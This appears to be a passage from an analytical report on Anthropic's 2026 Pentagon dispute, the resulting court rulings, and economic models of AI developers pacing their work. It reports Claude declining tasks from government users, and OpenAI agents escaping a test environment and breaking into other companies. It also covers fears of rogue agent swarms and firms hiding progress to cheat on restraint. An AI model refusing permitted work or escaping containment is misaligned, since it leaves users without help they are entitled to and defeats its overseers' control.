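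It is debatable whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was a withdrawal. Anthropic never stopped supplying the Pentagon and would have continued on the old terms. It refused to allow two uses, and the government ended the rest of the relationship. The case belongs with the others because Anthropic knew the likely consequences of refusing and could lawfully have avoided them by signing the new terms.

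### What the rivals signed

xAI agreed to supply models for classified systems that February on the "any lawful use" standard. OpenAI announced its own classified deal late on 27 February, hours after Trump's order. Google's followed in April.

| Developer | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rejected terms | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare | None it could enforce technically |
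| xAI, February 2026 | No published limit | No published limit | None published |
| OpenAI, February 2026, amended in March | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Access only through the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety filters and cleared staff |
| Google, April 2026, as reported | "Should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | Google adjusts its filters at the government's request |

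OpenAI's and Google's terms cover the same two subjects as Anthropic's but bind the Pentagon less. OpenAI's limit on weapons applies only where the law or the department's own policy already requires human control, and the department can change its policy. OpenAI argued that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Its cloud-only requirement does offer some protection, since a model that runs only on distant servers is hard to build into a drone that must work without a connection. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", and he later apologised for the memo's tone.

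Anthropic's refusal probably influenced the wording of these contracts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees before the deadline that his company shared Anthropic's two limits. Within days of signing, after heavy criticism, OpenAI strengthened its clause on surveillance, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Developers were then expected to address both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so there is a stronger case that the dispute affected rivals than that Google's exit from Maven did.

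However, none of the three held out for Anthropic's wording. If they had, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits or do without the leading American models. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, when Anthropic's bargaining position was strongest.

### Could a supplier's limits make an operation fail?

The government's main argument was that an army cannot depend on software whose maker might restrict it at a critical moment. In a four-page memo on 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running a "black box" under a hostile company's control. He also said that Anthropic had told officials in December they would have to call the company for permission to depart from one of its limits, and that an Anthropic executive had later questioned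 a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the operation was the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Supporters of the Pentagon made the point more generally. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the military, not to a technology company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the president, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

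Anthropic replied that it had no such control, because once it has delivered a model it cannot open, change or switch it off, or see what users ask it. Updating Claude means replacing it with a new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test first. Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object to Claude's role in the overseas operation. In the company's view, the December conversation was about an offer to make exceptions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage terms. The company's lawyer told the appeals court that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

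By late March the government had dropped its claim about sudden shutdowns and was arguing instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of the model. It conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The new argument is harder to dismiss, since a developer does shape each new version and a buyer's tests may miss something. But it applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI.

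The government's strongest evidence was that Claude had more than once declined tasks from government users. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported this from the appeals court's opinion. The example in the record before Lin involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. A commander could still reasonably worry about a model that refuses an order, but that is a reason to test the model thoroughly or buy another one, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch.

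### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Congress assigned disputes under them to different courts. Anthropic therefore sued twice on 9 March, in San Francisco and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
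| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a system |
| Early order | Judge Lin blocked the measures on 26 March | The court refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Final ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld by two votes to one on 25 September |

Lin granted Anthropic almost everything it asked for. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She relied partly on the government's behaviour. Its records had not described Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation. Officials were also discussing cooperation on Mythos, a new Anthropic model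 that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

Her order struck down Hegseth's designation under Section 3252 and his ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and stopped federal agencies from carrying out the president's directive. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She did not order anyone to use Claude, and the Pentagon remained free to choose other suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

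The D.C. Circuit considered the 2018 law, whose definition is broader. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, explains that the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word implied ill intent, as does "sabotage", which appears beside it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that it meant only to operate or control something skilfully, so the court looked at "what Anthropic does, not why". On this reading, training each version of Claude and setting limits on its use is enough to count as manipulation. Katsas also considered the Pentagon's warning that an over-constrained model might stop working and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

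Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as guarding against deceptive, intentionally subversive acts, not the open enforcement of contract terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI also controls how its model behaves, through its own safety filters. If the Pentagon found those filters too restrictive, the majority's reading would seem to cover them too.

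The two rulings are compatible on the law. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, but her decision did not control a case under the 2018 law. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including the parts that contractors build or run. It may not bar contractors from using Claude for unrelated work, and other agencies may buy it. Because a request to suspend the second designation was refused in April, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude all summer while Lin's order was in force.

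The two courts' findings on the government's motives are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit found that the government acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. The courts considered slightly different kinds of speech and different sets of measures, and Lin had more evidence. Trump's and Hegseth's statements of 27 February, which repeatedly complained about the company's ideology, fit her account better.

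On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated its record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

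### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. The designation threatened larger losses in Anthropic's other business. More than a hundred corporate customers asked the company about it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. According to Reuters, the company says the designation has already cost it billions. The court record supports this figure only as a forecast, since Lin's order of 26 March stopped the widest measures within a month.

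The September ruling may bring back some of that loss. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The law does not require that, but a contractor may find it simpler than keeping Claude out of one part of its business.

Anthropic kept growing despite the dispute. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026, two weeks before the ultimatum expired, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put its value at $965 billion in June. The government cited the rise in court as proof that the company had not been harmed, and Lin answered that the rise reflected the protection her injunction gave. The refusal may have helped a little with consumers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order, and many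 people announced they were giving up ChatGPT. But most of the growth came from businesses buying Claude for programming and office work, and there is no good reason to attribute that to the dispute. A smaller supplier, or one that depended on defence work, might not have survived four weeks of uncertainty.

### What changed at the Pentagon

By 10 September, Michael said, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude and would finish by the end of the month. Palantir's Maven system had switched months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Finishing then would slightly exceed the 180 days the department allowed itself in early March, but would still be fast for a model so deeply embedded in its systems. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models better than Claude and found xAI's Grok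 faster, but he is a party to the dispute, and no independent comparison is available. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, though the complaint was mainly about the government portal's limits, such as its inability to run AI agents.

Other suppliers had therefore replaced roughly all of Claude's general military work within seven months. The outcome for the two uses that Anthropic refused is less clear. The Pentagon insisted in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the refusal withheld nothing the department wanted at the time. Otherwise, the department now has other suppliers with weaker restrictions, and their work on classified networks is secret.

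The department kept its demand for "any lawful use". Michael called relying on a single model a mistake and said that the first priority was to have several. With several suppliers, the Pentagon will lose less when one leaves, so it will have less reason to give in to a company that threatens to withdraw.

The situation with Mythos was the opposite. Anthropic announced it in April and at first kept it from the public because of its hacking skills. Within weeks White House officials were talking to Amodei about it, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department, had reportedly begun using it. Few other developers could have offered anything similar at that point. The administration remained divided, and in early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official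 reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### Congress and public opinion

In March Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons, and from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation. Senator Adam Schiff also began work on a bill. Like the city bans on facial recognition, such a law would apply regardless of the supplier. The dispute very likely prompted Slotkin's bill, given its timing and subjects, but the bill had poor prospects from the start because her party was in the minority.

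Support for Anthropic in court was unusually broad. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, the libertarian Cato Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed briefs on its side. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in their personal capacities, although their companies took the work. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. These people all cared about the subject, and app downloads are a poor guide to what everyone else thought.

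The September ruling could make other contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Trade associations had already told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. If a supplier objects only in private and then signs, rivals have no example to follow and legislators can't cite the objection.

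## Whether one AI developer slowing down would slow the others

Other suppliers replaced nearly all of Claude's military work within seven months. Rivals could just as easily overtake an AI developer that slowed its research, but they would face a risk that Baidu did not when it took Google's users. If a developer lost control of a very capable model, the damage could reach its competitors along with everybody else. A rival that believes this has its own reason to slow down and may be more willing to do so once another developer has, but it may also decide that the lead has become easier to win.

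Economists published two models of this choice in autumn 2026, while the developers were arguing about it in public.

### A prize for one and a danger for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a developer spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and the rest on customers, and finishes in 18 months. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower developer is better prepared at each stage but spends longer with dangerous models.

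Each developer tries to maximise

payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

The first factor is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe. H is the average of the three developers' accumulated hazards, and an H of 1.39 means a 75% risk of catastrophe. The second factor lowers the value of finishing by r = 0.25% for each of the T months it takes. B is what a surviving company is worth whether or not it leads. Π, the prize for commercial leadership, is three times B, and p is the developer's chance of winning it. A one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

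A catastrophe at any one developer would eliminate all three payoffs, but each developer counts only its own loss. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the accumulated hazard of its own research by at least 0.083, which lowers the three-developer average, H, by about 0.028. Under a common rule that set one speed for all three, the extra month would be worthwhile if it lowered each developer's hazard by 0.0025. This threshold is lower mainly because slowing together doesn't change anyone's chance of winning the prize.

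Gan then holds one developer to a low research share and works out how the other two respond.

| Research share of the restrained developer | Research share of each rival | Risk if it holds back alone | Risk if all three do the same | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (full race) | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

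By Gan's formula, a cut from 50% to 35% delays the rivals by only about two months, because computing power keeps growing and research has diminishing returns. Most of the fall in risk from 75% to 57% comes from the restrained developer's own research becoming safer. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%.

Even so, the replacement rate is below zero, because the rivals cut their own dangerous research instead of replacing what the first developer gave up. None of the exits from search, telecoms or cloud services did as well.

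The formula also shows why no developer volunteers. Putting Gan's figures into it gives these approximate payoffs, in multiples of B:

| | Restrained developer | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One holds back to 0.06% | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| All three hold back to 0.06% | 1.59 | 1.59 |

If one of the three developers slows down alone, it loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in 80. Each rival's payoff more than doubles, because it has one fewer competitor and a better chance of surviving. All three would do best under a common rule to slow down, but each would then gain by speeding up again.

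### When rivals speed up instead

When one developer slows down, its rivals have two opposing incentives. The contest between those still racing becomes closer to even, so each month of lead counts for more. But each of them also expects to win more often, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. Which effect is stronger depends on Π/B, the value of leadership relative to what every surviving company keeps anyway. If one of N developers slows slightly, the others slow too when Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up when it is smaller. With three developers the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so the others don't respond to a slight slowdown. If one developer drops out almost completely, the threshold is about 1 under the same formulas, so rivals would race harder only if leadership were worth less than what every surviving company keeps.

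All of these figures describe a scenario. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offered the 75% risk, the 18 months and the three companies as judgements in a worked example. Gan assumed the size of the prize and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose 50%. He cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe were 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, or the race lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed 50%. Gan also ran the model with a 25% risk, which a common rule cuts to about 4%, but he gives the effect of one developer holding back alone only for the 75% case.

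The model probably makes slowing down alone look better than it is, because it leaves out revenue during the race. In the model, a developer that falls behind doesn't lose customers to rivals, who would then spend the money on chips. The model also fixes each developer's research share for the whole race, so no developer can wait to see what another does.

### Racing, pacing or both

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change their development speed at any time, to anything from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm is beyond the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.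 "Pacing" means advancing level with the threshold.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety. The last column uses g = ½, α = 2 and β = 1.

| Effective hazard | Which behaviour is stable | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, while constant racing is unstable | Above 1 |

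When the hazard is low, neither firm would slow down even if it could trust the other, because both value the growth they would lose more than the safety they would gain. When the hazard is high, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

The middle range matters most for a developer considering slowing down first. In that range, both firms would earn more by pacing, but the result depends on what each expects of the other. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slowed while its rival kept racing earned 0.340, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. If the rival was willing to pace, the same slowdown led to lasting restraint by both firms, but only after the rival had raced to catch up, so the leader had to give up its lead.

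This restraint can break down when firms can hide their progress. Suppose a firm's new capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, after a lag. A firm can then pretend to pace while racing, and build a lead before its rival reacts. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, with a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, honest pacing is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival finds out at once, 0.395 after a lag of half a time unit and 0.410 after a full unit. Pacing therefore breaks down once the lag exceeds about 0.6 time units. Above the upper limit, the danger alone keeps firms pacing, however long the lag.

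Anything that lets rivals see inside a developer sooner makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. In the extreme case, Gan finds that if all three developers published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the speed of the common rule. But the findings would also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a letter calling on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

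Three years later, the request came from inside the industry. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its systems, and warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that one company could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would change who was in front without starting the wider public deliberation that was missing.

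Anthropic thinks an effective pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Each developer would also have to check that the others had stopped. The company considers this harder than arms control because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead.

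Gan's figures support Anthropic's claim that one developer pausing alone achieves much less than a joint pause. But a fall in risk from 75% to 57% would still be an enormous benefit to everyone outside the industry. The case against pausing alone is strongest if the developer that takes over is less careful, which is Anthropic's other worry and corresponds to a higher h' in the replacement formula. Gan's model can't be used to test this because its three developers are identical.

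### The employees' statement and Amodei's plan

Support for slowing down grew after OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had accidentally escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The statement later reached 1,386 signatures.

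The signatories did not ask any employer to slow down. Axios reported that they acknowledged competition made it too costly for one company to do so alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. That makes the statement weaker evidence of staff pressure than the 2018 Project Maven protest letter, which Google's management had opposed.

In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on making their models safe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved agents might be able to take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

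1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same continuing access as an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

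Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. That step would not slow the company much, but it is sensible to take alone because it lets rivals see sooner what Anthropic is doing. However, if only one company has evaluators inside it, it learns nothing from them about the others. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support for pacing, but supporting a joint slowdown does not commit anyone to slowing first.

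### Self-interest and the option of simply stopping

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race at the time. He writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be independent. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there and backs them with fines, but evaluators invited by a developer may end up wanting jobs there. He compares the plan to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

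The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* had earlier attacked Amodei's previous proposals to let the federal government block models that failed safety tests. It compared them to drug companies writing approval rules so expensive that generic drug makers could not enter the market.

A motive of this kind does not make a proposal wrong. Gan's common rule would reduce the danger while protecting the leader's position, because it leaves everyone's relative place unchanged. Karpf's point about the stock market flotation is harder to answer. Anthropic could slow its research somewhat without waiting for anyone, but it has not announced whether, or by how much, it would do so alone. The middle rows of Gan's first table suggest that a developer making a partial cut alone achieves a certain share of what the same cut by everyone would achieve. That share is similar to the one for a full stop,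 and the developer gives up less.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training more than once. Altman said that the July break-ins had forced the company to pause its training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

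There is no public sign that another developer paused in response, but the pauses are a poor test of the theory. Each was short and followed a fault in OpenAI's systems, so a rival could reasonably see it as OpenAI making repairs. OpenAI also did not ask others to join. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop its most important work for eleven days and then resume, but not that it could sustain a pause long enough for safety research to catch up.

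### Withheld models and promises to pause

Developers have held back finished models since 2019. That February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages until November, but in August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model. Other groups published models of similar size that year. OpenAI's caution prompted a long debate among researchers about how to publish risky work, but it delayed access to the technology by only months.

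In 2022, Anthropic kept a version of Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. Google likewise kept its conversational model LaMDA from the general public. Their restraint did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT that November, and ChatGPT's success led both companies to open chatbots to the public the following March.

Written commitments have spread more readily than actual slowdowns. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied the training of stronger models to safety measures and committed the company to pause if those measures were not ready. OpenAI published a similar framework in December and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to adopt similar policies. Governments had been asking for such policies since autumn 2023, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, but its rivals adopted much of its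 policy's structure.

AI developers later weakened their strictest safety promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what others did, reasoning that stopping while competitors continued would not make anyone safer. Rivals had adopted similar policies, but this had not given them confidence that any of the others would stop.

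Withholding a model also doesn't necessarily slow its developer. Anthropic's staff used Mythos while the company kept it from the public. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it also widens the gap between what the developer has and what its rivals can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a wider gap makes pacing harder to sustain.

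### Why the developers cannot simply agree

If developers agreed to slow down together, they might break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and selling products.

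A company that pauses on its own does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers only agreements. Felstead finds that a joint pause becomes legally riskier with the features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, duties to notify each other, verification and penalties for cheating. A joint pause would be easier to defend if each developer signed a separate contract with the same outside auditor, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

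Safety may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. A court might treat catastrophic risks differently, but a company could find out only by going through years of litigation and risking triple damages. If Congress required developers to stop at defined danger levels, this legal risk would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

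On 18 September 2026, days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

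The subscribers will have to show more than similar statements, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own to support a claim of conspiracy. One developer can therefore lawfully slow down, let others see that it has, and hope that they follow, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. An offer to slow if rivals do the same, like the one Anthropic made in June, is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as unlawful in other industries even when nobody accepted.

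### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

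The accord's outside auditor resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, which he had published about two weeks earlier. The timing suggests that the plan may have influenced the accord, but outside testing was already a familiar idea, and the accord does not require developers to publish the results or give auditors the same access as employees.

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention speed, so Gan concludes that it would not slow the race. In his model, the audits could still reduce risk by making developers spend more on safety. If all three raised safety's share of their computing power from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. But greater safety also makes racing less dangerous, so the developers would raise research's share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. With the same safety spending and a common speed, the risk would be about 4%.

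The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise competition concerns, although standards are easier to defend than limits on output. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. If it did so without limiting the speed of development, every developer would have to accept auditors but could still decide how fast to develop AI.
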